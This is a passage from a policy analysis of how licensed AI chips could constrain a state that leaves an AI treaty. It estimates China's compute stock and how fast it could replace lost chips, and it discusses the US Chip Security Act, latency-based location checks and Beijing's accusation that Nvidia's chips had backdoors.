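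A state that lost the equivalent of one million H100s and could add half a million a year would replace them in two years. Until then it could use its chips that run without a license, which in China's case are all the chips it owns today.

### What China owns now

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one.

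Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 figures, 1.12 million chips for China out of 20.2 million worldwide, are almost certainly in H100-equivalents too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and China's at just over 5%, which fits 1.12 out of 20.2. China must own more than 1.12 million physical chips, because most of them are weaker than an H100. Removing them all within a year, as MIRI's withdrawal terms require, would therefore mean handling well over 3,000 a day.

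The 1.12 million leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and news reports to estimate that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would raise China's total to about 1.8 million. The 90% range for smuggled chips is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

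In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. The two figures may cover different periods, and newer chips do more computation per watt.

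In the newest overall count, dated October 27, 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72% in the United States. A count from a few months earlier put China's share at 5%, but it estimated who owned the chips and excluded smuggled ones, while the October count uses customs records to work out where chips went. Adding the smuggled chips to the earlier count raises China's share to about 9%, so the two counts roughly agree.

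China's own statistics also give a similar figure. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops (billions of billions of 16-bit operations a second) in June 2025, and a projection of 1,037 by the end of that year. An H100 provides about a thousandth of an exaflop, so the projection equals about one million H100s.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, while Epoch AI's October figures imply about seven times. The research firm Bernstein also estimates about seven, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

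### How much of the stock a license could reach

None of these chips needs a license today, so China would lose none of them if licenses lapsed now. A treaty could try to make some of them require licenses through firmware updates, but the obstacle would differ for each part of the stock.

Owners of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents have good reason not to declare them. Huawei controls the firmware of its Ascend accelerators, so a foreign public key could be added only with Beijing's consent. The best candidates for an update are chips that China imported legally, such as Nvidia's H20s, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The rest of China's computing power, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, is a mixture of Ascends and imports such as Nvidia's H800. A successful update campaign would therefore miss well over a third of China's computing power, and probably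 most of it.

Imported chips will lose much of their value within about four years as they age, but Huawei keeps adding new chips of its own. It already runs a large data center, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, on its Ascend chips alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 by early 2028. Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or two years' work for 16 H100s. At the same efficiency, Horinger would reach that limit in about three and a half hours. The site might well be less efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed it would need only a day and a half. China could therefore break a low cap immediately after a lapse, without replacing any chips.

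Competing at the frontier is harder. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, and Huawei's Ascend chips are difficult to train on. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, updated in September 2026, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

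### What China can make in a year

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. UDN gives the same figure for 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources. Those 1.5 million chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

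In an earlier comparison, from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Huawei's capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and was projected to fall to 2.2% in 2027. The estimates differ by a few percentage points, but in each, Huawei grows more slowly than Nvidia.

Each Chinese chip is also weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, while UDN reports a roughly fourfold gap between the companies' best chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was making enough of them.

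The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and its breakdown of that year's production shows that Huawei still depends on foreign parts.

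| Ascend model | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Without foreign memory, Huawei would have made about 990,000 chips, all versions of the 950, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. That is the safer figure to use for a state that has just left a treaty, because it may face new sanctions.

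Fabrication is another limit. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's chips in this class work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Both problems come partly from lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. ASML does not ship China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more faults. Analysts cited by UDN think China would need at least ten years to build machines equal to today's best, and the most pessimistic say fifty.

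Other Chinese companies make accelerators, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI does not estimate their production, but it assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026 and 65% in 2028. If the other companies turned their share into computing power as efficiently as Huawei, they would produce about a third as much computing power from CXMT's memory as Huawei in 2026 and about half as much in 2028.

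According to UDN, China aims to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### How long replacement would take

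To use the formula, suppose that China joined a treaty, bought locked foreign chips and then left. The table below considers three losses. The smallest, 1.12 million H100-equivalents, equals China's whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. The second, 3 million, comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which warns against selling China that many H200s in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The largest, 10 million, is a hypothetical figure for a China that relied heavily on imports.

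| Yearly output, in H100-equivalents | 1.12 million lost | 3 million lost | 10 million lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (2026, without foreign memory) | 2.2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 880,000 (2026, with foreign memory) | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 11 years |
| 1 million (2028, Chinese HBM only) | 1.1 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| 12–18 million (2030, optimistic) | 3–5 weeks | 2–3 months | 7–10 months |

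The output figures come from Epoch AI, except the 500,000, which is calculated from its breakdown. The last row assumes that China's memory industry grows much faster than most analysts expect.

The date of the exit therefore matters more than any other number in the table. A lapse in 2026 or 2028 could set China back years, but by 2030 it might set China back only months. If negotiating the treaty took four years and filling data centers with locked chips took several more, the locks could be fully in place only when a lapse would no longer delay China much.

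The formula also assumes constant output. If China lost 3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, made 1 million that year and was on course to make 12 million in 2030, it would make about 3.5 million in 2029. It would then replace the lost chips in about 19 months, instead of the three years the formula gives.

H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic speed, and Huawei's chips probably do less in practice because their software is less mature. But running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 output to match the memory bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s, and at that rate China could replace the bandwidth of three million lost H100s in about 13 months. Commercial AI services might therefore return well before frontier training did.

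Replacing the lost chips would not restore China's position relative to other countries, because they would keep adding to their own stocks. At its 2026 production rate, China would need 3.4 years to replace three million chips. In that time, Nvidia would make the equivalent of 78 million H100s at its own 2026 rate.

A government that planned its exit could shorten the wait for replacement chips by stockpiling parts. Chinese firms stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 export controls, and a treaty's notice period would give them another known deadline. HBM contains no license check, so the authorizer could not disable stockpiled HBM by letting a license lapse.

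### Would fear of a lapse speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A lock could affect Chinese industry long before anyone refused to renew a license. Buyers who think foreign chips might stop working have a reason to choose domestic ones, and the extra sales would pay for factories that shorten the time China would need to replace lost chips. Beijing has already publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, partly over suspected off-switches.

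How strongly the risk of a lapse would push buyers toward Huawei depends partly on prices. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about $20,000, which gives the B300 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If both chips stayed useful for four years, a company that cared only about arithmetic would choose the Ascend only if it expected the B300's license to lapse within about 14 months. But the two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often limits how fast a chip can run models, so even a small risk of a lapse could lead a company that mainly runs models to choose the Ascend.

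Export controls are the closest real test, and analysts disagree about their effect. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that they correlate with faster Chinese chip production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI thinks such work could improve Huawei's software as Chinese developers find and report bugs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* adds that export controls have historically done little to stop technology from spreading in the long run.

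The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, disputes that selling China more American chips would slow its chip industry. It argues that Huawei's problem is a shortage of manufacturing equipment, and that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sold. On this view, American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing Huawei's chips. Some evidence supports the point about demand. According to UDN, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that new state-funded data centers must use only domestic chips.

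Nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls, and some of its growth depended on foreign components. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because restrictions on chips increase China's demand for its own, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how much of that demand its factories can meet.

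A license lock would act like a restriction on chips, since it would make foreign chips less attractive without making Chinese chips harder to produce. If the treaty also relaxed the controls on chipmaking equipment in return for China's membership, it would probably speed up Chinese chip production. If the controls stayed, the extra demand for Chinese chips might mostly raise their prices for several years. If the Institute for Progress is right that Beijing will favor Huawei anyway, the lock would add little to the effect of that policy, but China would also never buy enough locked chips for a lapse to hurt it.

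### Renting chips abroad and getting help from allies

A departing state might be able to rent replacement chips rather than own them. Chinese developers already rent accelerators in foreign data centers, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power as of November 2026. For training the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes in a year. These estimates are very uncertain, since ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third in April, before it changed its model.

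Licenses would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad, because each license applies to a chip, not to the customer using it. If China left a treaty and Malaysia stayed, the authorizer would keep renewing licenses for chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese company could go on renting them. To prevent this, the members would need a separate rule about customers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two require computing providers to check who their customers are, and only the MIRI agreement restricts cloud access for states outside it.

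The United States has adopted such a rule. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department has required a license for supplying chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have 90 days to comply. ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce this, and notes that the rule does not yet cover data centers inside the United States.

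Rented chips have two advantages for the remaining members: the host can cut off the customer without any lock, and the departing state's engineers never touch the hardware. Renting would therefore be a poor substitute for the chips the state lost if every country with large data centers belonged to the treaty and enforced its rules, but a good one if a single large host stayed outside.

An ally that remained a member could help less openly. It could let the departing state's researchers work under the name of a local company, or ship it chips and report them lost. Locks would help against false loss reports and smuggled accelerators, because the chips would soon need license renewals. An ally could also send memory, which needs no license. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei's domestic supply, an extreme case it considers implausible, would raise Huawei's output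 in 2028 from 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. At that rate, China would replace three million lost chips in a little over three months.

### States that make no advanced chips

Most countries have no domestic chip output to put into the formula. If Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates lost a million locked accelerators, it could recover only by unlocking them, renting others or finding a new supplier.

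Finding a supplier would be difficult. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast the world can build AI data centers, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. The treaty's members would presumably refuse to sell to a state that had left. China might sell if it was outside the treaty, but Huawei can't fill its domestic orders, so Beijing would have to divert chips from its own companies to supply a partner. Tom's Hardware reports that demand has already raised the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20%.

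A lapse would therefore hurt chip importers most. Some importers might still be dangerous, since a few large data centers are enough to train an advanced model. But the treaty would depend mainly on the United States and China, and a lapse would do the least to constrain China and whichever country controlled the manufacturers.

A country can control an important part of the supply chain but be unable to make AI chips alone. The Netherlands has ASML but no factory that produces leading AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the world's HBM but relies on others for the leading processors. Either could disrupt the remaining members' production by leaving, but it would struggle to replace the chips it lost.

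### What a treaty would have to control

The obvious way to close the gap is to lock Ascend chips as well, which would increase what China lost by leaving. Suppose a treaty had somehow locked the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China owned at the end of 2025, along with three million imported chips. At 2026 output, China would need 5.4 years to replace what it lost, instead of 3.4 if only the imports were locked. It would also start with almost no computing power, instead of keeping 37%.

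Locks on domestic chips would not reduce what Chinese factories could produce after China left the treaty. Huawei would still have the designs for today's unlocked Ascends and could resume making them once the inspectors were gone.

Inspectors would first have to make sure every new chip had a lock. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors monitor the factories that make HBM and processors, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each accelerator until it reached an approved data center, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

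Inspectors may have trouble recognizing the chips. Scher and colleagues expect them to identify AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, but half of the Ascends that Huawei will make in 2026 will probably have none. To identify those, inspectors would have to look for other features, such as the circuits that multiply tables of numbers.

To slow a state's recovery after it leaves, a treaty would have to limit chip factories, for instance by capping their output or restricting the machines they can buy. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would track chip production. Only two would cap production, and the same two would control exports of chipmaking equipment.

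Any of these measures would demand much more of China than a lock on imported chips, which China can refuse by not buying them. A lock on Ascends would give other governments power over chips that China developed largely to escape such power. Foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's suppliers, including two new factories whose ownership Tom's Hardware describes as unclear. A cap on equipment would require Beijing to accept by treaty a restriction it has spent years trying to overcome.

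China would almost certainly demand the same in return, including inspectors at Nvidia's suppliers and a share in the keys to American chips. That would make the treaty fairer but not necessarily easier to sign, because the United States would be putting about seven times as much AI computing power under shared control as China.

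## American chip-security bills and China's fear of off-switches

A share in the keys to American chips would mean little to Beijing if it suspected that the chips also had a secret off-switch. In July 2025, less than three months after an American senator introduced a bill to track exported accelerators, China accused Nvidia of selling chips with such a switch. The dispute is the closest thing to a test of whether a major power would accept chips that other governments could stop. The test is imperfect because the bill covered only the chips' location, and the United States alone would have controlled the alleged switch.

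### What the Chip Security Act would require

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, proposed two controls on AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The chips would contact a secure server whenever they went online, so that officials could work out roughly where they were. Chips without a proper export license would not start.

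Only the first part, location verification, became a bill. The Chip Security Act, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before companies export them or move them between or within foreign countries. Foster co-sponsored the House version with Republican Bill Huizenga.

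The Senate text leaves the method open, so a manufacturer could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical device. Exporters would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, much like the register in MIRI's draft treaty. If a country left a treaty, the remaining members could use such a record to see how many chips that country had, but the chips would keep working.

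This first stage would not let anyone stop a chip. In the second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That phrase seems broad enough to cover slowing a chip down or disabling it. If the Secretary of Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, the department would have to make it mandatory within two years of finishing the study. An off-switch could therefore become compulsory about three years after the bill passed, apparently without another vote in Congress.

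The second stage concerns illegally acquired chips, but a mechanism that can disable those can presumably disable lawfully bought chips too. The study could also recommend mechanisms that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, which would do little to reassure a government worried about American control of its data centers.

Under the Chip Security Act, foreign buyers who accepted the checks could get looser export controls and larger shipments. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is based on a similar trade of chips for inspection. But the Act would apply only to exported chips, so American data centers would not have to accept the checks.

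### Beijing's accusation and Nvidia's denial

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited "serious security issues" (Bruce Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025) and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

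In the passage Schneier quoted, the regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of a chip. It may have mistaken proposed features for existing ones. American researchers had been publishing designs for location checks and operating licenses since at least January 2024, and Congress was considering a bill about chip location, but this did not show that the H20 had such features. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that the bill appeared to have fueled Chinese concerns, although it required neither kill switches nor backdoors.

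Nvidia replied within about a week. Its statement was in both English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. In it, the company told Beijing that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or spyware, and told Washington that they should never have them.

Reber, writing for Nvidia, argued that a built-in off-switch would help hackers by creating a single point of failure. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. His historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and Reber said the government's access undermined users' confidence.

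These arguments apply only partly to a chip with an operating license. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas a license need not give the authorizer access to any data. Much of Reber's case is against secret backdoors, and a treaty license would be public. He lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that use Nvidia's processors, but the licensing proposals mainly cover accelerators in large data centers. His argument about a single point of failure is stronger, because the loss of a signing key or a shared design error could affect every chip that relied on that key or design.

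Reber's assurances to Beijing did not include an independent examination of the H20, and even an examination could have missed a well-hidden flaw. An honest denial would also cover only the chips and firmware that existed at the time. Nvidia could in principle add a license check in a later firmware version, if owners installed it. The regulator could therefore reasonably have feared a future off-switch even if its claim about the H20 was false.

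### Chinese purchases after the dispute

Despite the dispute, President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger accelerator than the H20. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that analysts immediately doubted whether the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If most of the approved chips were H200s, they would have increased China's declared stock of computing power by more than half. If the chips had been fitted with locks, they would have been the first large stock in China to run on operating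 licenses.

Chinese reluctance is the most likely reason that chips the United States had approved had not shipped, but conditions attached to the approvals may also have caused delays. Chinese customers still bought less advanced chips from Nvidia. The company made $2.4 billion from selling them to the region in the three months to October 2026, as Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, although it told investors to expect no revenue from China.

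Beijing might have feared that Washington would track or disable the chips, and it also wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. Either motive, or both, could explain why it discouraged purchases. A public warning about backdoors would serve either purpose, so the warning alone can't show which mattered more.

Good evidence supports the industrial motive, including official pressure on companies to buy domestic accelerators. Transformer reported plans to triple China's AI chip production within a year of the H20 dispute. Chinese companies also kept using smuggled Nvidia chips and renting others abroad, where a foreign government could cut them off more easily. The companies, at least, seem to have thought the computing power was worth the risk.

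A Chinese company that needs accelerators this year may accept a risk that its government won't, since the government has to consider a crisis in which Washington tries to shut off thousands of chips at once. Beijing's support for Huawei could be a response to that fear. Chinese-made accelerators give the country income and technical skill, and also protect it from a foreign supplier.

A treaty would have to address the two motives differently. Open designs and joint inspections might reassure Beijing if it mainly feared a secret switch. But if it mainly wanted to build up Huawei, access to Nvidia's designs would not persuade it to depend on locked imports. The treaty would then have to offer something else, such as access to better chipmaking machines, which would also help China replace the locked chips after leaving the treaty.

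### How the delay in a reply limits a chip's distance

While Beijing was discouraging purchases, Nvidia was developing a way to locate its chips. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

Satellite navigation would not work well for this purpose. Its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data center, and an owner can fake them easily. The alternative is to send the chip a message from a server at a known place and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

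maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance.

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them four milliseconds after contacting it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 26 through optical fiber, which carries signals at roughly two-thirds of that speed.

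A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network, a slow computation on the chip or a move to another country could each cause it. Each reply time sets a maximum distance from a server, so an inspector who uses several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location to the area within all of those distances.

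The reply also has to come from the right chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for an accelerator in China. The chip therefore signs its reply with a private key that should never leave it. If someone extracted that key, the ordinary computer could sign the replies too. Unlike Petrie's main security blocks, location checks depend on a secret inside the chip.

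*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates probably assume different coverage. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so a working system might need fewer new ones. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 310 of Nvidia's B300s, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

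A location check can catch a smuggler who expects a chip to pass as legally exported. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If those chips had been required to report from Malaysia or Singapore, missing or slow replies would have raised an alarm, but the alarm would not have stopped the chips from working.

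A state leaving a treaty could disconnect its chips from the servers. The other members would already know who had the chips and roughly where they were. To restrain the state, an authorizer would have to make license renewals depend on location, for example by signing a seven-day license only for a chip that had just replied from an approved site. That rule would be most useful before an exit, because licenses would soon lapse on chips that a government had falsely reported lost.

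### Industry objections and Nvidia's change of policy

American chip companies opposed the bill early. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a full review of whether they were technically feasible. The committee approved a location-verification bill in March 2026. That month, the association, which includes Nvidia, objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to the news site Infobae.

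Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view, telling MIT Technology Review that company representatives had assured him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Infobae noted that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment or confirm his account.

Both accounts could be partly true. Nvidia had demonstrated location software three months before the association objected, so its engineers were capable of the basic method. But an optional tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that has to work on every exported accelerator, even when the owner tries to fake the chip's location. The association also spoke for companies other than Nvidia.

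The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objected, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, that compulsory location features could compromise the systems that use the chips. Any new function that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another place to look for weaknesses. The seriousness of the danger depends on the design, however. A small program that only signs replies is much easier to check than one that can change how the chip runs.

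Nvidia launched its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program that collects data on their accelerators and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

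The program can read data from a server but not change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported. An owner can therefore check that this program contains no off-switch. The Chinese regulator had asked what the chip's own firmware or circuits can do, which the source code does not reveal.

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that overseas neoclouds would have to use the tool, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small fraction of Nvidia's yearly output. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement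 would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations during audits.

The new policy weakens one of Nvidia's earlier arguments. In August 2025, Reber distinguished dangerous hardware controls from optional software that customers control themselves. Fifteen months later, some customers had to accept the software to keep doing business with Nvidia on its usual terms. The tool still can't stop a chip, so the policy doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial of kill switches, but it shows that an optional feature can become compulsory when political pressure grows. If Nvidia ever offered chips with a license check that was switched off, a foreign government would have reason to worry that it could be switched on later.

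### The bill as of early December 2026

The Chip Security Act advanced as part of the annual defense bill. The House passed its version on July 22, 219 to 206. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act by November. The Trump administration had not endorsed it. Beijing denounced the act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

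Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include all three in the final defense package. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Passage looked likely because Congress has approved a defense bill every year for about half a century.

The requirement appears to have become more flexible since Cotton introduced it. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 allowed a year instead of 180 days. According to Infobae, the version under discussion in November 2026 would accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies as well as signals from chips. Eastland described a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. A company might therefore comply without adding new functions to its accelerators, which would address some of the technical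 objections but make cheating easier. It is also not yet settled whether the final text will keep the study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

The related bills could matter more to a treaty than the tracking requirement. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling China Blackwell-class accelerators, for at least 18 months according to Eastland and permanently in the version Lau and colleagues describe. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Together they would slow China's efforts to replace lost chips, but they would also keep it from acquiring many foreign chips whose licenses could later be withheld to restrain it.

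### Foster's plan for a license check

The Chip Security Act would not disable diverted chips, so Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reported that under his plan, each advanced processor would need an operating license and would have to verify it before connecting. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*, an article about the same plan from the Israeli outlet ynet, says a chip would not run at all without an active license.

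This revives the part of Foster's 2025 plan that did not become law. His party's control of both chambers from January 2027 may help him, but many Democrats who support tracking have not said whether they would support a lock. Nvidia would presumably oppose the requirement, which it has called a permanent flaw.

No bill text has appeared, so the most important details are unknown. If a chip checked its license only once, when its first owner installed it, the license would have no effect after a lawful buyer's country left a treaty. Requiring monthly renewal would give continuing control to the authorizer, probably the United States government or a company acting under its rules. Foster also has not said publicly whether American owners would need licenses.

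| Arrangement | Who would control it | Could it stop a chip? | Which chips it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | US Commerce Department | Not at first, though a later stage might allow it | Exported advanced chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | No | Chips whose owners install it, now including overseas neoclouds by requirement |
| Foster's plan for 2027 | Probably the US government | Yes, if it lacked a valid license | Advanced chips; details unknown |
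| A license under an AI treaty | Several member states | Yes, if enough members refused to renew | Members' licensed chips, potentially including American ones |

### A switch held by one government and a license held by several

China's reaction in 2025 suggests that governments will judge a chip partly by what they fear it could be made to do. China's regulator publicly raised the possibility that Nvidia's H20 could be tracked or shut down, although the bill then before Congress required only location checks and Nvidia denied that the chip had either function. A license check would confirm the more serious fear, that the chip could be shut down.

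Other importers may react differently. Transformer reported a concern that compulsory tracking could drive customers from American suppliers to Huawei, but Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. A country such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might accept some foreign control to get better accelerators. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds will provide some evidence once customers have had time to comply, look for exceptions or buy elsewhere, but only about tracking, which is less of a burden on them than an operating license.

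China might also find a treaty license easier to accept than the alleged switch it complained about, which would have been secret and controlled only by the United States. A treaty would disclose its licenses, and China could hold one of the keys needed to sign renewals. If American accelerators needed the same signatures, China would gain power over the United States in return for accepting a limit on itself. Nobody appears to have publicly asked either government to accept such an arrangement, so the H20 dispute offers only indirect evidence of how they would respond.

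The dispute may overstate or understate how strongly China would oppose chips with off-switches. Beijing may have exaggerated its fears to help domestic manufacturers or influence negotiations over export controls. But it was reacting to chips that probably had no off-switch, and it might object far more strongly to chips that openly had one.

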